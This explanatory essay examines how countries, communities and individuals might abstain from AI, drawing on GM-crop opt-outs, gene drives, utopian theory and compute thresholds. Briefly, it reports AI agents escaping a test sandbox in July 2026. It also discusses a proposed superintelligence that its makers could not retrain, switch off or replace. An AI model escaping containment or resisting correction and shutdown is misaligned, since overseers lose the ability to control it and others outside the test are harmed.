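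Staying neutral is a gamble, but it looks less foolish compared with the alternatives. A world war or an escaped superintelligence would hurt a neutral country as much as one that had picked a side. Picking a side mainly means that a country would be treated better if that side wins and worse if the rival does.

Whether those who abstain can hold out depends largely on whether the leader's advantage would keep growing. AI research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time, and these might slow the leader enough for others to catch up. The leading companies have so far stayed within months of each other, but this is only weak evidence against the model, which is mostly about a stage when AI does nearly all of the research. If progress levels off before then, AI Scenarios finds the outcome much harder to predict, but still expects middle powers to lose influence if foreign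 companies automate large parts of their economies.

An essay from Forethought starts from an equally gloomy forecast, in which the United States might produce 99% of the world's output. It argues that American allies should bargain now, while the United States still needs their chips, machines and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. They should demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. They can make a cut-off more damaging to the United States by hosting data centres, buying shares in AI companies and using a lot of AI. Forethought also wants them to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States refuses, so that their threat to do so is credible.

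Access to AI might be enough to keep such countries rich. If AI saves a German factory €100 million a year and several companies compete to supply it, the factory might pay €20 million and keep the rest. Germany would gain from AI without training a frontier model. But if one government controlled the supply, it could charge almost the whole €100 million or cut the factory off. In 2026, for example, the United States barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

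To guard against that danger, Forethought suggests giving allies a way to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks the deal, and later building a superintelligence that would refuse to help anyone crush another country. Forethought acknowledges that the second idea would be hard to carry out. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it, which means permanently handing over military and political power to an AI. Checking such a promise would be like predicting who would win a civil war.

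Forethought advises middle powers not to build their own frontier AI, since they probably couldn't catch up. So its plan suits a country that abstains from building AI but uses it everywhere. It wouldn't help a country that also wanted to abstain from using AI, because heavy use is part of the leverage. The pact of middle powers against superintelligence aims to stop the race instead of profiting from it.

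Whether a country can stay neutral depends on what the superpowers think they are racing for. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, describes three possible worlds:

| How the superpowers treat AI | What they do | What a middle power needs | Room for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as a weapon | Share the best models only with trusted allies | A role its patron can't easily replace, and tight security | Very little |
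| Both as a product, like oil | Sell it widely | A steady income to pay for chips and models | The most |
| The United States as a weapon, China as a product | One restricts its models; the other sells cheaply or publishes weights | A choice between costly access to the frontier and cheaper, older AI | Some, but a wrong choice could be costly |

The events of 2026 look most like the last row, since the United States added new controls on chips and Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models. For now a country can run a Chinese model without promising anything to either side. It would lose that option if the Chinese companies stopped releasing their models' weights, or if a few months' delay came to matter in a war.

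### If nobody needs people's work

Forethought and AI Scenarios both deal with relations between countries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control within each country without a war, a coup or an AI rebelling.

The argument starts from the fact that governments have always needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have always needed workers and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people power even where they have no vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. As AI does more of the work, leaders have less reason to keep people content. Companies replace staff with AI, and governments rely on it, to keep up with their competitors.

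The losses then reinforce each other. Companies that employ hardly anyone can still pay for lobbying, and the laws they obtain make it easier to replace more people. AI may also come to write much of what people read, and culture may change in ways that suit the new economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with humans permanently unable to influence what happens to them, even if each AI system does roughly what its owner asks.

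People who abstain from AI can still lose power because of it. A carpenter who never uses a chatbot loses the leverage of a strike once machines can build houses. The Amish are even more exposed because they depend on the state's tolerance, which exists partly because citizens value religious freedom and can vote for it. If the government stopped responding to what citizens wanted, the Amish would lose a protection they can't provide for themselves.

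One of the critics' replies is that people could have their own AI systems, which would warn them about what was happening and bargain for them. This helps only if those systems are loyal and as good as those of companies and governments. It also helps abstainers much less than people who use AI, so an abstainer would need a lawyer or a neighbour who used it.

Another reply is that abstainers could live on money from AI companies without using their products. Pension funds hold shares in these companies, and a government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income. But shares and benefits depend on laws, and people would have to defend those laws after losing the power to strike.

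The historical evidence is mixed on whether those who abstain could hold out. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes have often ignored their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its example suggests that having strong institutions before the money arrives is important. Rich countries also look after pensioners and people too disabled to work, although the economy doesn't need their labour. However, those people have relatives who work and vote, and having such relatives would matter less in a fully automated economy.

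The prediction that the loss would be permanent is the hardest part of the argument to assess. A gradual change gives people time to notice and vote against it, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that any country that did so would lose out to its competitors. This answer relies on Dafoe's mechanism, so it needs the same conditions. A country with secure borders and enough wealth could accept slower growth to keep its people in charge.

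### Refusing AI at work, at the bank and at the doctor's

Pressure on individuals to use AI now comes mostly from employers. In most of the United States, a company can require employees to use AI and fire those who refuse. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said in 2025 that he had fired engineers who hadn't tried the company's AI coding tools by his deadline and had no good excuse. Some workers have bargained for protection. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred film and television companies from requiring writers to use AI. Federal law also requires employers to accommodate religious objections unless doing so would substantially burden the business, so a Haredi programmer who objects on religious grounds has a stronger claim than a colleague whose objection isn't religious.

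The evidence is mixed on how much abstaining from AI lowers pay. The accounting firm PwC calculated in 2025 that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than other jobs in the same occupations. But those skills include building AI systems, which few people can do, so the figure overstates what an office worker loses by avoiding a chatbot. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to their pay records. They found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours by 2024, and ruled out an average effect of more than about 1%. Since then, AI has become able to finish a day's work by itself, so a programmer who refuses to use it probably loses much more pay now.

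Employers may also decline to hire people who refuse to use AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 66% of business leaders said they wouldn't hire someone without AI skills. Both companies sell AI products or training, and managers don't always do what they say in surveys. But using AI can also hurt a worker's reputation. In experiments published in 2025, researchers at Duke University found that people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got other kinds of help.

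A bank customer who wants to avoid AI often can't tell whether the bank is using it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a machine. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that this right can cover a credit score if the lender relies heavily on it. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the customer can ask for a person to review the decision, though Article 22 doesn't stop the reviewer from consulting an AI.

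Older customers have campaigned to be served by a person. In 2022 Carlos San Juan, a retired Spanish doctor, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a petition called "I'm old, not an idiot", and Spain's banks agreed to keep their counters open for longer. In December 2025 Spain passed a law that lets customers of large companies ask for a person instead of an automated service. The White House had proposed a similar right in 2022, to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", but never made it binding.

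Others want a right to live offline. In 2023 voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added one to their constitution, with 94% in favour. The German group Digitalcourage is campaigning for a national right not to be forced to use digital services. Laws that keep an older option open can last a long time, as in Massachusetts, which has required shops to accept cash since 1978.

California requires clinics to tell patients when AI has written a message about their health, and how to reach a human, unless a doctor or nurse has read the message first. Another California law forbids health insurers from letting AI alone decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. Neither law gives patients a right to care without AI.

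Refusing AI can also mean getting worse care. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A woman who asked for the usual method would take up more of the radiologists' time and get a less sensitive test. The law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that people might do better with a right to a well-designed machine decision than with a right to a human one. He may be right for most patients, but that doesn't mean someone who understands the difference and still wants a human should have to accept the machine.

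People who abstain from AI may be unable to afford human services once most other customers switch to AI. Suppose a bank branch costs $500,000 a year to run. If 5,000 people use it, the cost is $100 each, but if nine-tenths of them switch to an AI service, the remaining 500 would have to pay $1,000 each. The bank then closes the branch, although nobody voted to abolish it and the remaining customers want it as much as before. A right to human service therefore has to include a rule about its price, or soon only the rich will benefit from it.

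### Security, essentials and a way back

People who abstain need protection from those who don't. The American state protects the Amish, and the sea protected Tokugawa Japan. A community that abstains from AI today would also need protection from hacking and perhaps from diseases designed with AI, and its protectors would probably have to use AI themselves. The Amish distinction between owning and using makes this easier to accept, since the Amish already rely on tools they wouldn't own. But the community would still depend on its protectors' goodwill, much like a country that has made the Vassal's Wager.

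Abstainers also have to compete with everyone else for ordinary things. If AI users become several times richer, abstainers could be priced out of land first, then out of services that depend on human labour. They would need some way to keep their homes, see a doctor, hold a bank account and deal with the government. Existing exemptions mostly protect old religious groups, so secular abstainers would need new laws.

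Finally, those who abstain need to be able to change their minds. Japan could after 1853 because foreigners were willing to sell it machines and teach its students. A group that abstains from using AI can start using it again quite easily as long as somebody publishes open-weight models. A country that has abstained from building AI may find it much harder to start, because it will lack chips and experienced researchers, and its rivals may not want to sell it chips.

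The same applies to people inside an abstaining group. An Amish teenager who leaves the community with an eighth-grade education can find work as a carpenter, which is one reason the Supreme Court wasn't worried about those who left. If AI takes over carpentry, the teenager may need skills that the community never taught.

People who use AI may also want to be able to go back to working without it. A hospital that has relied on AI for 20 years may have no radiologist left who can read a scan alone. Abstainers who still train people to do such work would be useful to everyone if the AI failed or became too expensive. In Yoder, the Court recalled that religious orders that isolated themselves from the world in the Middle Ages had preserved important values of Western civilisation.

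## How could some build while others abstain?

A farmer can't keep out a neighbour's pollen the way a medieval monastery could shut its gates. When European Union countries disagreed about genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose DNA scientists have altered, they needed rules that let some places grow them while others refused. Those rules have been in force for more than ten years. A smaller precedent is a plan to release engineered mice on two American islands, where residents had a say before anyone had designed the mice.

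### Europe's opt-out from GM crops

Before 2015, a country that wanted to keep out a crop the EU had approved generally needed new scientific evidence against it. Many governments had other objections, such as the effect on small farms. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave them two ways to refuse. A country can ask for the approval to leave out its territory, and the request succeeds unless the company behind the crop objects within 30 days. If the company objects, or the country decides later, the country can pass its own ban on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. The ban can't contradict the EU's assessment of the crop's risks, which applies to every member country. A country that changes its mind can opt back in without asking the company.

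Nineteen of the EU's then 28 members opted out of growing MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Seventeen excluded their whole territory. Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not England. Monsanto, which sold the seed, did not object to any of these exclusions.

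Farmers elsewhere kept growing it. Anses, the French food safety agency, put the area at 70,317 hectares in 2024, with 906 in Portugal and the rest in Spain. Romania chose not to opt out, yet nobody there has planted a GM crop since 2015. *Romania Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (2025), a US government report, attributes this to strict tracing requirements, trouble selling the harvest and the rules for keeping GM and non-GM crops apart. Permission to build AI might likewise be of little use to a group if the conditions attached were too burdensome.

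Countries that grow a GM crop must take measures near their borders with countries that ban it, unless geography makes this unnecessary. Inside a country, growers try to keep the GM content of ordinary maize below 0.9%, the level at which the EU requires a label. Spanish plant breeders recommend either planting 12 rows of ordinary maize between GM and ordinary fields or sowing the fields two to four weeks apart so that they flower at different times.

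Vives-Vallés, Corujo and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence field trials between MON810 and conventional maize in Mallorca*, tested both methods on an island with strong sea breezes. They planted a field of ordinary maize directly beside GM maize, downwind and downhill, and about 1.2% of its maize was GM. They calculated that a border of ordinary maize little more than two metres wide would have brought it under the limit. In a second trial on another farm, the GM share was 0.16% when they sowed both fields at the same time and 0.001% when they sowed the ordinary maize 29 days later.

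Mallorca's organic growers still say that coexistence is impossible, because their plots are small and they can't use contaminated seed. They and the scientists can agree about the pollen but disagree about how much contamination is acceptable. A school that refuses AI faces the same question when it decides whether a spelling checker counts.

Someone also has to bear the burden of the separation. *Analysis of International Coexistence Management of Genetically Modified and Non-Genetically Modified Crops* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes two approaches. EU guidelines make GM growers responsible, although only 16 of the 27 members have reported laws on the subject, and Spain never put its 2004 draft into effect. In the United States, farmers who want to sell GM-free food must keep the pollen out themselves, in return for the higher price they get. People who avoid AI mostly have to do the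 work themselves, as in the American approach. The data scientist, for example, has to scroll past AI answers every time she searches.

The opt-out covers growing GM crops but not importing or eating them. Liu and colleagues report that in 2023 the EU imported 13.4 million tonnes of soybeans, 89% of them GM, and 20.1 million tonnes of maize, 28% of it GM, or about 17.6 million tonnes of GM crops in total. In 2015 the Commission proposed letting countries also ban GM food and animal feed, but the European Parliament (2015) rejected the idea, fearing it would be unworkable or bring back border checks. Planet Ark's *European lawmakers reject national bans on GM food, feed imports* (2015) quotes the health commissioner calling Europe's position "very paradoxical", because citizens distrusted GM crops while livestock farmers depended on them. A country that refused data centres while its businesses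 relied on foreign AI models would be in much the same position.

A recent law will narrow the opt-out. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders edit without adding genes from species they couldn't cross with them. If an edited plant could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, it falls into category 1, which is exempt from GM law, so the opt-out won't apply to it. Countries will still be able to refuse to grow category 2 plants, which have more complex edits, and GM crops such as MON 810. The law applies from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

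A practical reason for the change is that laboratory tests can't distinguish some edited plants from ordinary ones. People who want to avoid them get some protection. Seed must carry a label, a public database will list the plants, and organic farmers may not use them, though an accidental trace won't breach the organic rules. Food made from category 1 plants needs no GM label, so buying organic will be the surest way for shoppers to avoid it. The law also shows that a right to abstain depends on definitions, because a higher authority can shrink the right by redefining the category, even if every national ban remains in force.

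### Gene drives that run out

In the Mallorca trials, hardly any pollen got far beyond the edge of the field, but a gene drive could carry a genetic change across a continent. An animal normally passes each version of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it and pass it to nearly all of their own. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but one country's release could alter the species everywhere.

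The biologist Kevin Esvelt has worked on a gene drive that fades out. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, describes a drive split into a chain. The useful change, A, gets its boost only from B, and B gets its boost only from C. Nothing boosts C, so it becomes rarer as its carriers breed with wild animals. Once C has gone, B stops spreading and dies out, and then A does too. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* likens the parts of the chain to fuel that the drive uses up.

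Noble and colleagues modelled five equal populations in a row, with 1% of animals moving between neighbours in each generation. They released the drive in the first:

| Drive | First population | Second | Third | Fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy chain | Nearly 100% | About 80% | About 20% | Negligible |
| Ordinary gene drive | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

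The percentages are the highest share of genes that carry the change. The daisy chain protects distant places well, but not neighbouring ones. If fewer animals migrate, the neighbour's share falls roughly in proportion, so the design suits islands better than adjoining counties. The daisy chain was also still theoretical when the EU's food safety authority reviewed it, and the authority expected only "some degree of spatial restriction" (*Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*).

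Esvelt also helped found Mice Against Ticks, which Buchthal, Evans and colleagues call "community-guided" in their 2019 paper of the same name. Many ticks pick up Lyme disease from white-footed mice, so the scientists hope to release mice that are immune to it on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, off Massachusetts. They approached the islanders before deciding how to engineer the mice. According to *Driving towards ecotechnologies*, most residents wanted any added DNA to come from white-footed mice, and the scientists adopted that plan. After many town meetings, each island's board of health appointed a steering committee with at least one outspoken sceptic.

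Under the plan, scientists would hold trials on other, mostly uninhabited islands. An independent board would report the results to the residents of Nantucket, who would decide whether to release the mice there, according to the MIT Media Lab. State and federal regulators would also have to approve the project. Releasing enough mice without a gene drive is expensive, but *Rodent-targeted approaches to reduce acarological risk of human exposure* warns that a self-propagating drive might spread uncontrollably. McGreal (2026) reports in *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* that the researchers were still exploring the idea in June 2026.

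These consultations address Hansson's complaint that informed consent lets people only accept or refuse a finished plan. But they are slow, and people keep catching Lyme disease in the meantime. Noble and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as the affected area grows, which suggests it would be especially hard to reach for AI, which affects everyone. AI companies could copy the staged trials by running a model on their own machines and switching it off afterwards, but once they publish a model's weights, they can't withdraw them.

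### Nozick's utopia and Alexander's archipelago

Crops and mice are single technologies. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks the broader question of how people who disagree about almost everything could share a society. He imagines that anyone can create a world by thinking of it, and that anyone living there can leave and create another. A world lasts only if its members can't find another they would prefer that would accept them. Nobody can exploit the members, because they would leave.

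Nozick's real-world version is a minimal state with many voluntary communities inside it. A community may be much stricter than the state, so it could forbid chatbots or share all its property, as long as people join freely and can leave. The main weakness, which Nozick points out, is that real communities get in each other's way and need someone to settle their disputes, while those in the imaginary version affect each other only by attracting each other's members.

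Nozick distinguishes "existential" utopians, who only want their kind of community to exist somewhere, from "imperialistic" ones, who want to impose it on everybody. Someone who wants an AI-free village is existential. It is unfair to call someone imperialistic for wanting nobody to build superintelligence if their reason is fear of being killed. They are asking for protection from risks that other people create, which even Nozick's minimal state is supposed to provide.

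The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the central power a larger role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Each group in his thought experiment gets an island and runs it as it likes. A central government stops the islands from attacking each other, deals with spillovers such as pollution, and makes sure that people can leave. It pays special attention to children, who must learn that other islands exist. Kukathas's archipelago has no central government with these duties, so Alexander's would do more for someone like Malki, who was afraid to contact anyone outside her community.

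The difficulty is limiting the centre's power. If it counts every effect on wages, schools and manners as harm, it will end up running the islands, but if it counts only violence and pollution, it may miss a dangerous training run until it is too late. To stop an island that already had very powerful AI, the centre might need to build AI at least as powerful, and the islands would then have to trust the centre because they couldn't resist it.

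### Bargaining through AI agents

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, would leave more to negotiation. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people can often settle a spillover by making a deal if bargaining takes little time and money. That is rarely true when thousands of people are involved. Krier hopes everyone could have an AI agent that negotiates for them, based on what they care about, at almost no cost.

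Suppose a data centre would gain $20,000 a month by running noisy generators at night. It has 500 neighbours, who have a right to quiet but would each accept the noise for $30 a month, or $15,000 in all. Both sides would gain from a deal, but if negotiating with each neighbour costs $50 a month, the total is $25,000 and the deal falls through. Agents that charge a few cents would make the deal possible. If each neighbour instead wanted $50 a month for the lost sleep, the data centre would have to pay $25,000, and the generators would stay off.

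If the data centre had the right to make noise, the neighbours in the second case would each have to pay it at least $40 to stop. The nights would be just as quiet, but the neighbours would be poorer. A legislature or court therefore has to assign the rights before the agents can bargain. Krier accepts that governments would still have to do this, enforce the deals and rule out the most serious dangers.

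Even if bargaining took little time or money, other problems would remain. A family that is short of money may accept $10 for noise that a rich family wouldn't tolerate for $1,000. If every neighbour must agree, the last to do so can demand most of the profit. A company might also announce a noisy project just to be paid to drop it, as the neighbour does with an ugly building in Nozick's example. People who refuse to use AI would need a human negotiator, preferably at the builders' expense. No payment could compensate people for a risk of extinction.

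### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways to check claims might now help small communities stay free too.

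This approach suits abstainers because many of the defences work for people who don't use AI. An air filter that removes viruses protects a pupil whether or not her school allows chatbots. The approach also needs less agreement than the other designs, since a town can improve its own ventilation without waiting for a treaty.

The order in which inventions arrive matters a great deal. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a germ could devastate one population but not harm another that is already immune. He also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which no defence could stop. The only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. Defences also take time to install. Fitting filters in every school would take years, while anyone can download a new model in an afternoon.

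In January 2025, Buterin wrote that if liability rules proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to gain time at a critical moment by cutting its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies to keep running. A plan meant to reduce people's dependence on central authorities would therefore rely on a very powerful one in an emergency.

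### Zones and sandboxes

Governments could also give builders a separate place to work, such as a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires every member country to set one up or share one. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still pay for any damage to others, and the regulator can stop the test. For a tool that sorts hospital appointments, this is a low-risk way to learn, and few outsiders have reason to object.

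The name "sandbox" can mislead, however, because a legal sandbox doesn't physically contain what is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test even though OpenAI wasn't trying to attack Hugging Face. A sandbox for such agents would need a working technical barrier as well as a permit.

A special zone is larger and lasts longer. China began trying out market rules in Shenzhen in 1980, then spread many of them to the rest of the country. Honduras had a worse experience with Próspera, a privately run zone on the island of Roatán. The Honduran congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, the company that runs Próspera responded with a claim for almost $11 billion, and the country's supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Investors want a promise that later governments can't break, but that also takes a choice away from later voters.

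Zones work best when a technology's effects stay inside them. A region could set aside land for delivery robots or data centres and let people decide whether to live nearby. A zone for superintelligence would separate builders from abstainers less than De Garis's distant planet, because the system could affect people outside the zone through the internet.

### The threshold rule

A threshold rule combines parts of these designs. Each group chooses freely below the threshold, as in Nozick's framework, and all groups are under common control above it, as in Alexander's. The rule divides decisions by how powerful the AI is, whereas Europe's crop rules divide them by subject, with safety decided in common and the rest left to each country.

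Whatever number of training operations marks the line, it will go out of date. If the operations needed for a given ability keep falling threefold each year and the price of computing stays the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today will get steadily cheaper:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $11 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.2 million |
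| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | $137,000 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | $15,000 |

To keep the same abilities under common control, the authority would have to cut the threshold to a third every year. After eight years it would be trying to stop projects that a small business could afford. A threshold therefore delays the spread of these abilities, and during the delay people need to develop defences good enough to make the old frontier abilities tolerable in anyone's hands. The authority could then stop lowering the threshold for those abilities and concentrate on newer ones. If the defences weren't ready, it would have to choose between allowing a known danger and monitoring ordinary computers.

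Nobody is an ideal choice to set the line. AI companies know the most about their models but profit from a generous limit. Legislatures have the best democratic claim but are slow. For example, the Commission proposed the EU's new plant-breeding rules in July 2023, and they will apply from July 2028. Over five years, a threefold yearly fall compounds to a factor of 243.

The plant-breeding law contains a useful compromise. The legislators wrote the criteria for category 1 themselves and let the Commission update them, but only as far as new scientific evidence justifies. An AI law could similarly name the dangers the line is meant to control and let an expert agency adjust the number. The number could also fall automatically each year unless the agency voted otherwise, so that a deadlock wouldn't weaken the rule. But a formula can be badly wrong. If the true yearly improvement were fourfold,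 a line that fell threefold each year would be more than four times too high after five years.

Counting training operations also misses some routes to a powerful model. A company can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model think for longer each time someone uses it. Under the plant-breeding law, a plant edited to tolerate weedkiller can't enter category 1, however small the edit. An AI rule could likewise put any model that gives real help with biological weapons under common control, however little training it took.

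### Three communities

Suppose three self-governing regions of one country share an electricity grid. Northgate hosts data centres and trains ordinary models with 10²⁴ operations. Elmford refuses AI in its schools and public services. Highpoint wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations. A joint council has set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

| Region | What it may do | What it may not do | What it owes the others |
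|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | Build up to the line and sell to anyone who wants to buy | Charge its neighbours for its power lines, or publish weights before the council has tested the model | The full cost of its grid upgrades, insurance for accidents and prompt notice of them |
| Elmford | Run its schools and offices without AI and turn away data centres | Ban chatbots in people's homes or block its neighbours' lawful projects | Freedom for its residents to study, work or move elsewhere |
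| Highpoint | Build up to the line, study safety and ask the council for permission to go further | Cross the line alone or pay somebody else to do so | Access for inspectors and honest records of its computing |

The council, in turn, owes Highpoint reasons for a refusal and a date for reconsidering it, because people also die when a treatment comes late.

The dispute over electricity is the easiest to settle. Suppose Northgate's data centres need $240 million of new power lines and each of the three regions has 40,000 households. If all households split the bill equally, each would pay $2,000, and Elmford's residents would pay a total of $80 million towards an industry they had refused to host. If Northgate's companies pay instead, as the table requires, Elmford's residents have no further complaint about the lines.

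Elmford's schools are a harder case. A pupil with poor sight may need a model to read aloud to her, and Elmford can make an exception for that. If another pupil wants to learn to program with AI, Elmford can pay for him to take a course in Northgate. But if half the class took the course, the parents who voted for a school without AI would lose much of what they wanted.

Elmford's public offices would come under pressure even if every official obeyed the ban. Residents are still allowed to use AI at home, so they could send the council ten letters for every one they used to send. Elmford would then need ten times as many clerks, a limit on letters, or AI to read them. A limit would most hurt people with complicated problems, who often have the greatest need to write.

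The council's vote on where to set the line creates another problem. Suppose Elmford wants it at 10²³, Northgate at 10²⁵ and Highpoint at 10²⁷, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own choice. Northgate's number would beat either of the others by two votes to one. Northgate could then continue its business while Highpoint, its most ambitious rival, was shut out, so Highpoint would have good reason to doubt that the council based its decision on safety. A panel whose members own no shares in AI companies would be more convincing, provided it published its evidence.

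If the council leaves the limit at 10²⁵, Highpoint could legally train a model as capable as the forbidden one in a little over four years. If the council cuts it to a third each year, the limit will fall to 10²⁴, the size of Northgate's usual training run, in just over two years. The limit Northgate had agreed to as a restriction on Highpoint would then restrict Northgate too. Northgate could still make its present models with fewer chips, but it couldn't keep improving them for much longer.

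Highpoint might also give up on the council and rent a data centre in another country. Elmford and Northgate would then face the same danger without the inspections. Their national government could punish Highpoint, but it couldn't shut down a foreign data centre without that country's help. The rules about schools, noise and power bills would still work, but the threshold would work only if every country able to host the training run enforced it.
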